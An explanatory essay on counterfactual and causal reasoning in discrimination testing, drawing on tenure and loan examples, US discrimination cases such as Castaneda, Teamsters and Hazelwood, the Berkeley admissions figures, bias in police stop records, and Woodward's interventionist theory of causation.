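# Counterfactual reasoning in discrimination testing: from a persistent pattern to a causal claim

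## The argument behind the test

Discrimination testing means finding out whether a person or group received a worse decision because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Courts do it when an employee sues. Economists and sociologists do it when they study hiring, lending or policing, and computer scientists now do it too because software makes or prepares many of these decisions. Testers can't observe the reason for a decision directly, so they look for someone who differs from the person complaining in race or sex and ask whether that other person fared better. This comparison depends on several steps of causal reasoning, and most disputes in the field are about one of those steps.

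In *Mutatis Mutandis*, the computer scientists Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) give an example in which a discrimination claim depends on whom the claimant is compared with. A university grants tenure on the number of publications alone. It refuses Clara, who has published 12 papers, and she files a discrimination claim. The university has also refused Mike, who has 12 papers, so compared with him she has no claim. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers has found that parenthood takes more working time from women than from men. If someone could estimate how many more papers she would have published if she were not a mother, Vincent, who has 18 papers and recently got tenure, might be the better match, and compared with him she has a claim. Álvarez and Ruggieri do not maintain that either man is the wrong choice, and they doubt that there is an easy answer to whom a court should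 compare her with.

### Terms and notation

Clara is the *complainant*, the person who says she suffered discrimination. Mike and Vincent are possible *comparators*, people from another group with whom a court or researcher could compare her. A comparator can be a real colleague or an imaginary one. Álvarez and Ruggieri call Mike a *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparator because he shares Clara's other traits. They call Vincent a *mutatis mutandis* comparator because his other traits are adjusted for the effect of her sex on hers.

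A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law forbids using as a reason to treat people worse. The list varies somewhat by country. A decision based on another arbitrary trait may be unfair, but it is not legally discrimination.

A *disparity* is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. For example, the average unemployment rate in the United States in 2002 was 10.3 percent for black workers and 5.1 percent for white workers, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004).

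Discrimination takes two legal forms. In *direct discrimination*, a decision-maker treats someone worse because of the protected attribute itself. In *indirect discrimination*, a rule that looks neutral puts a group at a disadvantage. The rough US equivalents are *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*. The panel's example of disparate impact is an employer who rejects everyone with an arrest record, when this policy reduces the hiring of disadvantaged racial groups and does little for the business. An employer can defend a neutral rule by showing a good enough reason for it, but direct discrimination in principle cannot be justified.

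*A* stands for the protected attribute, *X* for the person's other traits and *Y* for the decision, and an arrow means that one thing causes another. In direct discrimination, A → Y, the attribute itself affects the decision. In indirect discrimination, A → X → Y, the attribute affects other traits, which affect the decision. If the tenure committee marks Clara down for being a woman, the discrimination is direct. If it counts only papers, and motherhood has lowered her count, the discrimination can only be indirect. *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, an earlier paper by the same pair (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2023), gives a similar example of a bank whose software accepts or rejects loan applicants on their salary and account balance. The software never receives their sex, but sex has already affected both figures.

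### How lawyers and social scientists word the charge

The causal wording of the charge is older than the arrows. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute against discrimination at work, bars employers from refusing to hire people, dismissing them or treating them differently in pay and conditions "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court majority read "because of" as the ordinary legal test of causation, which is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes.

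Title VII's disparate impact provision also uses a causal verb, but there the cause is the employer's practice. The complainant must show that the employer uses a practice that "causes a disparate impact on the basis of race" or another listed attribute. Race defines the groups across which the harm differs. If she succeeds, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. *PopResume* (2026), a study of AI models that screen job applications, treats this second stage as causal too, with liability depending on whether the disparity arises through business needs, which is permissible, or through an impermissible route.

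*Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2000) defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably "on grounds of" racial or ethnic origin than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The words "would be" let a court compare the complainant with a hypothetical person. Under the same article, indirect discrimination occurs where an apparently neutral rule would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. The directive also requires the other side to prove that there was no discrimination once complainants establish facts from which a court may presume it.

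The sentence that writers on causation like best comes from a minor American case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996). Bethlehem Steel dismissed Cathy Carson, who is white, before her probation ended. A white supervisor fired her and another white employee replaced her, but she maintained that the reason was race, because she thought a black co-worker was more to blame for the trouble in the department. The trial judge thought she could not make out even an initial case because her replacement was also white. The Seventh Circuit disagreed. It imagined an employer who keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of the staff but keeps any white worker in the top half. A black worker who ranks between the two lines and loses his job has suffered race discrimination, even if the employer later hires another black worker. The court wrote that the central question in any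 such case is whether the employer would have made the same decision if the worker had belonged to another race (or sex, age group, and so on) and "everything else had remained the same". Carson still lost, because the company had explained that she was a mediocre worker who could not get along with her colleagues, and she had too little evidence that the real reason was race.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the causal diagrams that the arrows come from, made this sentence famous outside the law. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, took it from a 1997 article, with "been" in place of "remained", and used it to guide his definition of a direct effect. In the letters used here, the direct effect of A on Y is the change in Y when A changes while X keeps the value it had before the change. Pearl called his formula a "direct literal translation" of the court's criterion.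 Legal scholars, however, do not count the decision as a major one, as the philosopher Lily Hu noted in *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019).

Social scientists came to the same question by trying to measure discrimination. The National Research Council panel defined racial discrimination in two parts, which resemble the two legal forms but are broader. The first is differential treatment on the basis of race that disadvantages a racial group. The second is treatment on the basis of other factors, without adequate justification, that has the same effect. The definition covers conduct that would rarely lead to a lawsuit, such as an interviewer interrupting minority applicants more often and so getting worse answers from them. It also covers harm that accumulates across areas of life. For example, estate agents steer families into segregated districts with poorer schools, and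 the children later earn less. The law can hold the agents liable for the steering but not for the lost earnings.

The National Research Council panel held that to measure discrimination, researchers have to answer the counterfactual question of what would have happened to a nonwhite person if he or she had been white. If Y_b is a person's earnings as a black person and Y_w is the same person's earnings as a white person, the effect the panel wanted to measure is the difference between the two. In a footnote, its members conceded that statisticians would strictly call this the effect of race. The panel was interested in the effect of discriminatory behaviour, and took a non-negligible effect of race to indicate it.

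Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived*, report that many social scientists, and some Supreme Court justices, define disparate treatment as an outcome that race caused. They add that researchers who hold this view believe they can confirm or discredit charges of discrimination by estimating the effect of race on the outcome. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves think the definition is mistaken.

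### The five steps

Álvarez and Ruggieri give two reasons why a complaint about unfair treatment should call for a statement about what would have happened in a different world. The first is an argument that starts from how discrimination looks from outside and ends with a test. They present it in one paragraph, but it can be separated into five steps.

1. Discrimination shows as a pattern of worse decisions that persists for a group.
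2. A pattern that is robust enough points to a cause.
3. A cause is something that would change the outcome if an intervention changed it.
4. So the charge of discrimination says that the decision would have differed had the protected attribute differed.
5. So a tester compares the complainant with a counterfactual counterpart, and a difference between their decisions confirms the charge.

Suppose that Clara's university refuses to promote a woman one year and promotes a man with a similar record. That might be an accident, a tired committee or one hostile vote. Now suppose that this happens to women there year after year, under different deans and in different departments. Luck becomes a poor explanation, and people begin to say that the university refuses these women because they are women. Álvarez and Ruggieri similarly write that because the unfair decisions persist, observers become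 fairly certain that the protected attribute is behind them. They connect this with a general view of causality as an "invariant force acting on the world", which keeps having its effect and so produces a regular pattern.

The third step defines "cause". Álvarez and Ruggieri use the philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist* account, which explains causes by what would happen under an *intervention*, a change to one variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable. On this account, a switch is a cause of the light's being on because flipping only the switch would turn the light off. The same idea underlies the two frameworks that most researchers use to estimate effects. One is the structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and unobserved factors. The other is the potential outcomes framework, which assigns each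 person one outcome for each possible state of the cause, like the Y_b and Y_w of the 2004 report.

The fourth step applies that meaning to Clara's case, with sex in place of the switch and tenure in place of the light. "The university refused Clara because she is a woman" then means "had Clara's sex been different, the university's decision would have been different". The judges in Carson's case asked nearly the same question.

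The fifth step turns the sentence into a procedure with two parts. The tester first derives a comparator for the complainant and then compares what happens to the two. In principle one could simply look at whether the comparator got tenure and the complainant did not. Álvarez and Ruggieri ask for more, on the ground that a single decision may owe something to chance and nobody would call a coin unfair after one throw. They compare probabilities:

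δ = P(Y = y | X = x′, A = a′) − P(Y = y | X = x, A = a)

Here x and a are the complainant's other traits and protected attribute, x′ and a′ are the comparator's, and y is the same decision in both terms, such as the grant of tenure. If people with the comparator's profile get tenure 60 percent of the time and people with Clara's profile 30 percent of the time, δ is 0.3. How large δ must be depends on the legal setting. Álvarez and Ruggieri argue that a difference that appears when only A has changed confirms both that the pattern exists and that the attribute has a role in it. In court, such a result counts as *prima facie* evidence, which raises a presumption that the accused can rebut.

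Issa Kohler-Hausmann, the legal scholar and sociologist who wrote the 2024 article with Hu, gave this way of thinking its usual name, the counterfactual model of discrimination. She criticized the model, arguing that race is bound up with the rest of a person's life. Álvarez and Ruggieri adopt the name and accept much of the criticism but keep the model.

### One person and her counterpart

Their second reason for using counterfactuals is that a discrimination claim of the kind they study concerns one individual, so the answer must concern that individual too. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) phrases the claim as an applicant might: "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". The paper argues that a statement like this can give the applicant grounds to demand that the decision be revoked. Statistics on how a decision-maker treats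 whole groups are instead used to measure whether it distributes benefits and harms unjustly.

The best comparator for a claim about one person would be that same person. The ideal test of Clara's claim would compare the university's decision about her with its decision in another life in which she was a man, but only one of those lives takes place. The National Research Council panel illustrated the difficulty with *The Sneetches*, a Dr. Seuss children's book about creatures whose privileges depend on having a star on the belly. A machine in the story can add or remove the star, so an observer could see how others treat the same Sneetch with and without it. Almost nothing comparable exists for people. The panel mentioned black Americans who passed as white, but the evidence about them is largely anecdotal.

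Testers therefore find or construct another person to represent the complainant as a member of a different group, and in choosing that person they assume something about how the complainant's life would have gone. If they compare Clara with Mike, they assume that as a man she would still have written 12 papers, and if they compare her with Vincent, they assume that she would have written 18.

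## What a persistent disparity shows

When a university turns down women with good records year after year, observers are often right to infer a cause. But that cause may not be the committee's view of women, and sometimes the gap comes from how the figures were collected.

### Chance

A disparity that persists is harder to attribute to chance because it covers more cases. Suppose the university refuses 6 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men in one year. Even if every candidate had a 50% chance of refusal, a gap of two or more refusals in either direction would appear in about half of all years. If the rates stay the same for ten years, the university refuses 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men. The gap is still 20 percentage points, but chance would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than one decade out of a hundred.

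In *Moultrie v. Martin* (4th Cir. 1982), a prisoner claimed that grand juries were racially unrepresentative and asked the court to consider only the figures for 1977. The court said that one year covered too few people to give "even a marginal inference of discrimination", and used the figures for 1971 to 1977 instead.

They were following the method of the U.S. Supreme Court in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican American convicted by a Texas jury, argued that Hidalgo County discriminated against Mexican Americans in choosing grand jurors. A judge appointed a few commissioners, who chose 15 to 20 people from around the county, and the judge then questioned them and picked the jurors. Mexican Americans made up 79.1 percent of the county's population, but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over eleven years, or 39 percent, had Spanish surnames.

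The Court compared this with the result of drawing the names at random. The standard deviation in the second line measures how much the result of such a draw typically differs from the expected number.

expected number = 870 × 0.791 ≈ 688

standard deviation = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

gap = (688 − 339) / 12 ≈ 29 standard deviations

Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, noted that social scientists begin to doubt that a difference is due to chance when it reaches two or three standard deviations. He put the probability of a departure like this one occurring by chance at less than 1 in 10^140. The shortfall also appeared every year, with the Spanish-surnamed share ranging from a low of 29.7 percent in 1964 to a high of 52.5 percent in 1972.

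The 29 measures how safely one can reject the idea of a random draw, not how badly the county treated Mexican Americans. It grows with the number of names, so the same 40-point shortfall on a single list of 20 people would come to between four and five standard deviations. Everyone already knew that nobody in Hidalgo County had drawn names at random, because Texas law told the commissioners to choose them, but nobody had explained why they chose so few Mexican Americans.

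Blackmun reasoned in one sentence that a large enough disparity is probably no accident, so unless the other side can account for it, a court has to infer that "racial or other class-related factors" played a part in the choice. Those other factors could include schooling, which is correlated with ethnic origin. The state's lawyer suggested at the hearing that schooling explained the gap, since a Texas grand juror had to be literate. The Court found that among people aged 25 and over, 22.9 percent of those with Spanish surnames had no schooling, against 1.6 percent of everyone else. It calculated that leaving out the unschooled brings the Mexican American share of this age group down to 65 percent, still far above their 39 percent share of those summoned. The Court preferred not to rely on this calculation, because nobody had tested its assumptions at trial and because the county checked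 literacy only after the commissioners had made their list.

The federal trial judge also thought wealth might explain the disparity, since the commissioners came from the better-off part of the county and might have picked people like themselves. The Supreme Court found it unnecessary to decide whether that would have been an answer. Partida won because the state had to explain the disparity and offered almost nothing. It never called the commissioners to testify, though only they could have said how they chose. Blackmun added that such disparities might have an innocent explanation in another case. The inference from a large disparity to discrimination therefore depended on a rule about who has to produce the evidence. Researchers can't rely on that rule because they have no opposing party who must respond.

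### Gross and lasting imbalance at work

The U.S. Supreme Court soon applied similar reasoning to jobs in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), which arose from a government suit against a national trucking company. In March 1971 the company had 1,828 line drivers, who hauled freight over long distances and earned more than its city drivers. Eight were black, all hired after the litigation began, and five had Spanish surnames. Before 1969 the company and its predecessors had regularly employed only one black line driver, in Chicago in the 1950s.

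Title VII does not require a workforce to match the local population, so Justice Stewart treated the imbalance as evidence of discrimination, not as the offence itself. He wrote that, unless something explains otherwise, an employer who does not discriminate can ordinarily be expected to end up "in time" with a workforce that roughly resembles the community. Each round of hiring gives the workforce another chance to move towards that mix, so a "longlasting and gross disparity" is stronger evidence than a brief one. He added that the evidence would be weaker if the sample were small or if there were signs that the general population differs from the pool of qualified applicants.

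The company admitted that its line drivers had been almost all white when Title VII took effect in July 1965, but said that business had then shrunk and few jobs had come up. Stewart replied that this would have been a forceful argument from an employer who had done virtually no hiring, but the company had hired hundreds of line drivers between July 1965 and January 1969, none of them black. The company also complained that the population figures included people who lived too far from a terminal, or were too old or unwell to drive a truck. The Court answered by comparing people who already worked for the company. Of the 2,919 white employees with driving jobs, 62 percent were line drivers, compared with 7 percent of the 180 black and Spanish-surnamed employees with driving jobs. All of these people lived near enough to work there, could drive and wanted a job, so none of those factors could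 account for the difference.

The government also brought testimony about more than 40 specific incidents. Feliberto Trujillo, who worked on the docks in Denver, applied to be a line driver in 1967, and a personnel officer told him that being a Chicano was one strike against him. Testimony like this identifies ethnic origin as the reason, which the percentages cannot do. But Stewart did not think such testimony was necessary, and in the next case he wrote that gross disparities alone may be enough for an initial case.

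In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the size of the disparity depended on which area's teachers were used for comparison. Hazelwood, in the suburbs of St. Louis, hired 405 new teachers over two school years, 15 of them black. The government compared this with the city and county of St. Louis together, where 15.4 percent of teachers were black. At that rate, one would expect about 62 black teachers among the 405, and the shortfall is more than six standard deviations. The district wanted to leave out the city, which was trying to keep its own teaching staff half black. In the county alone, 5.7 percent of teachers were black, so the expected number was 23 and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations.

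The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide what to compare Hazelwood's figures with. Among other things, he had to find out how far the city's policy had changed its teaching staff "from what it would otherwise have been", and whether the city had drawn away teachers who might have applied to Hazelwood. These are counterfactual questions. In a case like this, they arise before anyone asks about a particular applicant, because measuring the disparity requires deciding what a fair employer's figures would have been.

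Justice Stevens saw no point in a new trial. He thought the city clearly belonged in the comparison, because a third of the teachers hired in one recent year had lived there, and that the true expected number was probably between 30 and 40. Even under the district's preferred comparison, he pointed out, the shortfall counted slightly against the district, since one of his law clerks had calculated that random selection would produce a gap that large only about 5 percent of the time.

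*Hazelwood* also shows that a disparity can persist after its cause has ended. In the first of the two years, only 1.4 percent of the district's whole teaching staff was black, more than six standard deviations below even the 5.7 percent benchmark. But Title VII had applied to public employers only since March 1972, and teachers stay in their jobs for a long time. A district that had refused every black applicant until 1972 and then hired fairly would still have had a nearly all-white staff for years. The Court therefore held that the appeals judges should have looked at recent hiring as well as the staff as a whole. It accepted that evidence of earlier discrimination might support the inference that discrimination had continued, especially where the employer's methods had hardly changed. The same caution applies to any figure that changes slowly, such as the share of women among full professors,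 because a persistent disparity may reflect past decisions more than current ones.

### Where a correlation comes from

Once chance is ruled out, something else must explain the pattern. The general form of this idea goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Papineau (2025) states in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* that if two quantities are correlated, either one causes the other, perhaps through intermediaries, or they have a common cause. Papineau calls this Reichenbach's Principle, although he is not sure that Reichenbach held it in quite this form. Reichenbach did hold that a correlation due to common causes disappears among cases in which those causes are the same. The common causes are then said to *screen off* the correlation.

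A persistent disparity is a correlation between a protected attribute A and a decision Y. Refusing a woman tenure does not change her sex, so Y does not cause A. A may cause Y, or the two may share a common cause.

Suppose a bank lends cautiously in a valley that often floods. It approves 30 percent of applications from the valley and 70 percent from the hills, and it ignores ethnic origin. One ethnic group settled in the valley four generations ago, and 80 percent of its members still live there, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. The bank will approve 38 percent of the group's applications and 62 percent of other people's. This 24-point gap will recur every year, whoever manages the bank, as long as the valley keeps flooding and families stay where they are. There is no gap among valley residents alone or among hill residents alone, so where people live screens off the correlation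 between origin and loans.

Here, residence is a *confounder*, a factor that is linked to the attribute and affects the outcome by a route that does not start from the attribute. A stable confounder produces a stable pattern, so persistence does not establish that the attribute is the cause. It rules out chance and little else. A regularity may also last for a century without being invariant in the interventionist's sense, which requires it to hold when someone changes the supposed cause.

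The same numbers could also have arisen from a different history. Suppose the group lives in the valley because landlords in the hills would not rent to it. Then origin affects residence, which affects the loan, and residence is a *mediator*, a factor through which the attribute has its effect. The charge that the bank's rule disadvantages the group because of its origin now looks much stronger. Papineau notes that when a third quantity screens off a correlation between two others, several causal orders remain possible. The third may lie between them, in either direction, or may cause both. The analyst has to find out from history which order applies to the loans.

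An analyst can also miss the third quantity altogether. Papineau writes that to draw firm causal conclusions from correlations, one must assume that the data include every common cause of the quantities in them. In his example, a survey finds that anxiety is correlated with high blood pressure. If social class causes both and the survey didn't record it, anxiety will seem to raise blood pressure. Epidemiologists and social scientists tend to think they can deal with this danger by choosing variables sensibly, while supporters of evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials.

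The principle has exceptions, and one concerns persistence. Venice's water level and the price of bread in London have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated over time, although neither affects the other. Any two independent quantities will be correlated in this way if each keeps rising or falling. If the share of women among a university's job applicants climbed for thirty years while its hiring rate fell because money was short, the two would be strongly correlated, but the correlation would not be evidence of how the university treated women.

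### The Berkeley admissions

Graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley is the standard teaching example of a gap with an unexpected source. For autumn 1973, the university admitted about 44 percent of its 8,442 male applicants and about 35 percent of its 4,321 female applicants. With this many applicants, the difference is roughly ten standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

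The 1975 *Science* paper that published the figures then examined the departments one by one, because each made its own decisions. Few admitted significantly more or fewer women than expected, and about as many admitted more as admitted fewer. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the numbers for the six largest departments, which accounted for over a third of all applicants.

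| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Overall, the admission rate for men was 15 points higher than for women. Yet women had the higher rate in four of the six departments and trailed by three or four points in the other two. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurred here because men and women applied to the departments in different proportions. More than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with only 7 percent of the women.

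Freedman and colleagues remove the difference by weighting the departments the same way for men and women. They multiply each department's admission rate for men by its total number of applicants, male and female, add the results and divide by the number of applicants to all six departments. They do the same for women. The averages are 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women. The 1975 article likewise found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women across the whole campus, once its researchers had pooled the departments properly.

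Many people who retell the story say that Berkeley was sued over the figures. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) describes a search for the judge's opinion and reports that there was never a lawsuit.

The gap would have lasted for as long as women kept applying to the crowded departments, so ten more years of data would have made the misleading figure look even more reliable. The departmental figures do not necessarily clear the university, though. An applicant's sex may well influence which subject she studies, so department is probably a mediator here rather than a confounder, and whether to hold it fixed depends on which kind of discrimination is being tested for. Similar admission rates also do not prove similar treatment, because they do not show how well prepared the applicants were. If the 108 women who applied to department A were much better prepared than the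 825 men, a fair committee might have admitted even more than 82 percent of them. If they were no better prepared, the committee favoured women.

### Poor precincts and nervous pedestrians

In policing, the other factors used to explain racial disparities have correlated with race for decades, and people disagree about whether they are alternatives to race at all. Kohler-Hausmann (2015), in *Detecting Discrimination In Policing*, reports that in New York City the black and Hispanic share of a precinct's population correlated closely with measures of social disadvantage in each census from 1980 to 2010. Precincts where at least three quarters of residents were black or Hispanic also had, on average, 2.6 times the rate of violent felony complaints of precincts that were at least three quarters white. When complainants challenged the city's stop-and-frisk programme in court, the city argued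 that the programme did not discriminate if an area's racial make-up no longer predicted the number of stops after allowing for poverty, crime and the number of officers on patrol.

Statistically, this resembles the valley and the bank, with disadvantage as the stable source of a stable pattern. Kohler-Hausmann objects to the underlying comparison. She argues that the state helped concentrate poverty and violence in black and Hispanic districts, and that these conditions are a large part of what has made race matter socially. A court that accepts the city's figures has decided that race may act on policing through poverty and crime without the law having to do anything about it, which is different from finding that race had no effect. On her view, choosing what to control for means choosing which grounds for police action are fair, a moral decision that the statistics can conceal.

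The same disagreement arises over the conduct of a single officer. The National Academy of Sciences' 2018 report on policing describes a hypothetical officer who questions a black pedestrian but not a white one. Perhaps one was nervous and the other calm, or the officer met one at night in an alley and the other at noon in a park, or he was looking for a suspect whom a witness had described as black. The report concludes that the officer's behaviour alone cannot show bias. Hu replies in *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020) that an analyst who treats the officer's suspicion as separate from race has already assumed that officers can perceive suspicious behaviour without perceiving it through race. If they can't, controlling for suspicion removes part of what the analyst set out to measure.

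### Who gets into the records

So far the figures at least covered everyone whom the decisions affected. Police records do not, because they begin when an officer stops someone.

Suppose officers see 100 black people and 100 white people in a month. They stop all the black people but only 20 of the white people, and use force on 15 of the black people and 10 of the white people.

| | Seen | Stopped | Force used | Force per stop | Force per person seen |
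|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 15% |
| White | 100 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10% |

Among everyone the officers saw, black people were 1.5 times as likely as white people to experience force. The stop records show the opposite pattern, because police used force on 50 percent of the white people they stopped and 15 percent of the black people. The records leave out the 80 white people whom officers let walk past, none of whom experienced force. If the officers carried on in the same way, the records would show the same false advantage for black people every month.

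Papineau counts this type of correlation as another exception to Reichenbach's Principle. It arises when someone looks only at cases that share an effect of two separate causes. Here the effect is a stop, and the causes are a person's race and how serious their misbehavior is. Officers stop black people for anything but white people only for something serious, so the white people in the records are the more serious cases even if the two groups behave alike in the street. Statisticians call the shared effect a *collider*, because the arrows from the two causes meet there in a causal diagram.

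Hu's *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference* describes a 2020 dispute among social scientists over how biased stops affect research on police violence. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo argued that if biased stops determine who appears in police records, the usual methods give wrong estimates of the effect of race, and therefore of discrimination. Gaebler and colleagues, whose paper came out in 2022, answered that other features of the data may make up for the bias. Officers may stop black people for more minor reasons, which would make force rarer in those stops, but those encounters may also turn violent more easily. If the two tendencies happen to be equal in size, they cancel out and the usual estimate is correct.

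The defence therefore needs an assumption called *ignorability*. Under this assumption, among stopped people whom the police described in the same way in their paperwork, black and white people were equally likely to face force, apart from any effect of race on the officers during the stop. Hu thinks this is very probably false. She doubts the whole approach because the data can't settle whether it is true. Whether analysts accept the assumption depends on what they already believe about how race works in policing, including whether a report of "furtive movements" is a neutral description.

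Suppose that in the imaginary case 20 people in each group were doing something serious, and officers used force on 10 of them in each group. The other 80 black people were doing next to nothing, and officers used force on 5 of them. An analyst whose records describe the conduct can compare the serious cases, find that officers used force in 50 percent of them in both groups, and correctly report that race made no difference to what officers did in those cases after the stop. But 5 black people suffered force in encounters that would not have happened if they had been white. No adjustment of the stop records can identify this discrimination, because the comparable white people are not in the records. Ignorability can at best support an answer about what happens after a stop. Finding out whether being black exposes a person in the street to more force requires information from outside those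 records.

That also takes assumptions. Comparing 15 percent with 10 requires knowing how many people of each race the officers saw, which stop records do not show. If they had seen 150 white people, the white rate would have been under 7 percent. As in *Hazelwood*, the result depends on the benchmark. One must also assume that officers record every use of force. Attributing exactly five cases to biased stops requires assuming that officers would have stopped each of the 20 white people if that person had been black. These assumptions are easier to believe than a lucky cancellation, and each gives researchers something definite to check. For example, body cameras and traffic counts could show whom officers see and let go.

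### Discrimination without a pattern

Discrimination can also occur without a pattern. In *Teamsters*, the government had to prove more than isolated or sporadic acts only because it had accused the company of a "pattern or practice". Senator Hubert Humphrey, explaining those words to Congress in 1964, said that single acts of discrimination by one business would not add up to a pattern, but he assumed that they were still discrimination.

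American law has a separate test for individual cases that uses no statistics. The complainant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied for an open job and was qualified for it, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection. The appeals judges in *Hazelwood* applied this test to 55 rejected black applicants and found 16 cases of discrimination. A court can use it to find discrimination against even the first black person who ever applies. Courts are less willing to infer discrimination against one person from a pattern. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court declined to infer from statewide figures on death sentences that race had affected one man's sentence.

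Two effects can also cancel each other out, leaving no disparity. In Papineau's example, the contraceptive pill may raise the risk of blood clots directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes clots. If the two effects were equal, women on the pill would have no more clots than other women, even though the pill was affecting their risk in both ways. The same can happen in hiring. Suppose a manager turns women away from the warehouse and men away from the front desk, in about equal numbers. The company's overall hiring figures will show no disparity between the sexes, but everyone he turned away for their sex will have a good claim.

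## What makes an attribute a cause

A manager can discriminate without producing a gap in refusal rates between men and women, and such a gap can arise without discrimination. So a woman who says that a firm refused her because of her sex is claiming more than a correlation between sex and refusals. On the interventionist account, which supplies the third of the five steps, she is claiming that changing her sex would have changed the firm's decision.

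Experimenters have long thought about causes this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward quotes Cook and Campbell's 1979 textbook on experimental design, in which they write that a causal claim implies that "by varying one factor I can make another vary". Philosophers objected that this definition looks circular, because manipulating something already means causing it to change, and that there are many causes humans can't manipulate, such as the moon's pull on the tides. Woodward's theory keeps the experimenters' idea and tries to answer both objections.

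### Seeing and setting

The standard example of correlation without causation is a barometer. When air pressure falls, the needle drops and a storm often follows. The needle does not affect the weather, and Woodward (1997) points out in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that adjusting the dial does not bring on a storm.

Suppose that pressure is low on 20 percent of days, that storms follow on 60 percent of those days and on 5 percent of the others, and that the barometer always reads correctly. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with a probability of 60 percent. Someone who pushes the needle down by hand, without looking at the weather, has learned nothing about the pressure and should expect a storm as often as on an average day. Pearl marks the second case with the operator *do*:

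P(storm | needle low) = 0.60

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.16

Pushing a barometer's needle breaks the link between air pressure and the reading, but the link between air pressure and storms remains, so storms come at their usual rate.

Hiring statistics give P(hired | woman), the probability that an applicant observed to be a woman is hired. A complainant who says she lost the job because of her sex is making a claim about P(hired | do(woman)), the probability of being hired if an intervention set the applicant's sex to female. One of these probabilities can be 0.60 when the other is 0.16.

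### Four conditions on an intervention

Only some ways of changing something show whether it is a cause. In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that a cause is whatever a free agent could use as an effective means to the effect. But an experimenter who looks at the sky and freely chooses to set a barometer's needle low on stormy-looking days will find that storms still follow low readings, though the needle does not cause them. A doctor who freely gives patients a useless drug may see them recover because they expect to.

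Woodward therefore drops the agent and lists causal requirements that the change itself must meet. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the sex stated on an application form affects who gets an interview. She changes that entry on some forms before the employer reads them. X is the entry, Y is the interview, and the intervention I is her change.

1. *I must be the only cause of X.* She tosses a coin for each form and writes "male" or "female" accordingly. If applicants can log in afterwards and correct the entry, it once more depends partly on them, and the condition fails.
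2. *I must not affect Y directly, by a route that avoids X.* If she writes the entry by hand and the employer guesses that handwritten forms belong to a test, he may invite those applicants whatever the entry is. This is the hiring version of the useless drug.
3. *Nothing that affects Y by another route may cause I.* If she writes "male" on the forms that impressed her most, the applicants' experience determines both the entry and the interview.
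4. *I must leave the other causes of Y as they were*, apart from those that lie on the path from I through X to Y. If she writes "male" on a form and deletes a maternity leave so that it makes sense, she has also changed the applicant's work history, which may matter to the employer by itself.

Woodward's 1997 version is stricter in that it rules out any correlation between the intervention and the other causes of Y, even an accidental one. In a trial with only ten forms, for example, the coin may happen to put "male" on those of the most experienced applicants. Woodward added this condition because he thinks two things can be correlated without any causal explanation, so he rejects the principle that Papineau names after Reichenbach.

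Nothing in the list requires human action, so a natural process can be an intervention if it has the right causal history. Scientists call such cases natural experiments. An intervention doesn't have to be physically possible either. Any real process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides in some other way, but Woodward thinks we can tell well enough from Newton's theory what a change in the moon's pull alone would do, and that this is enough to make the moon a cause of the tides.

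### Cause and effect defined

On this account X is a cause of Y, in given circumstances, if some intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. The size of the effect is the difference between two interventions. If B stands for the circumstances and E for the average value, the effect of changing X from x′ to x is

effect = E(Y | do(x), B) − E(Y | do(x′), B)

When Y is 1 for an interview and 0 for none, each group's average is its interview rate. If 30 percent of the forms marked "male" by coin flip lead to an interview, compared with 24 percent of those marked "female", the researcher estimates that marking a form "male" rather than "female" raises the interview rate by 6 percentage points.

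This is the *total* effect of X, by whatever routes it acts. Woodward also defines X as a *direct* cause of Y if changing X would still change Y after separate interventions had fixed every other variable in the model. Whether a cause counts as direct therefore depends on what the model contains. If a model of Clara's university contains only sex and tenure, an arrow runs directly from sex to tenure. If the model also includes publications, and the committee considers nothing else, that arrow disappears and only the route through publications remains.

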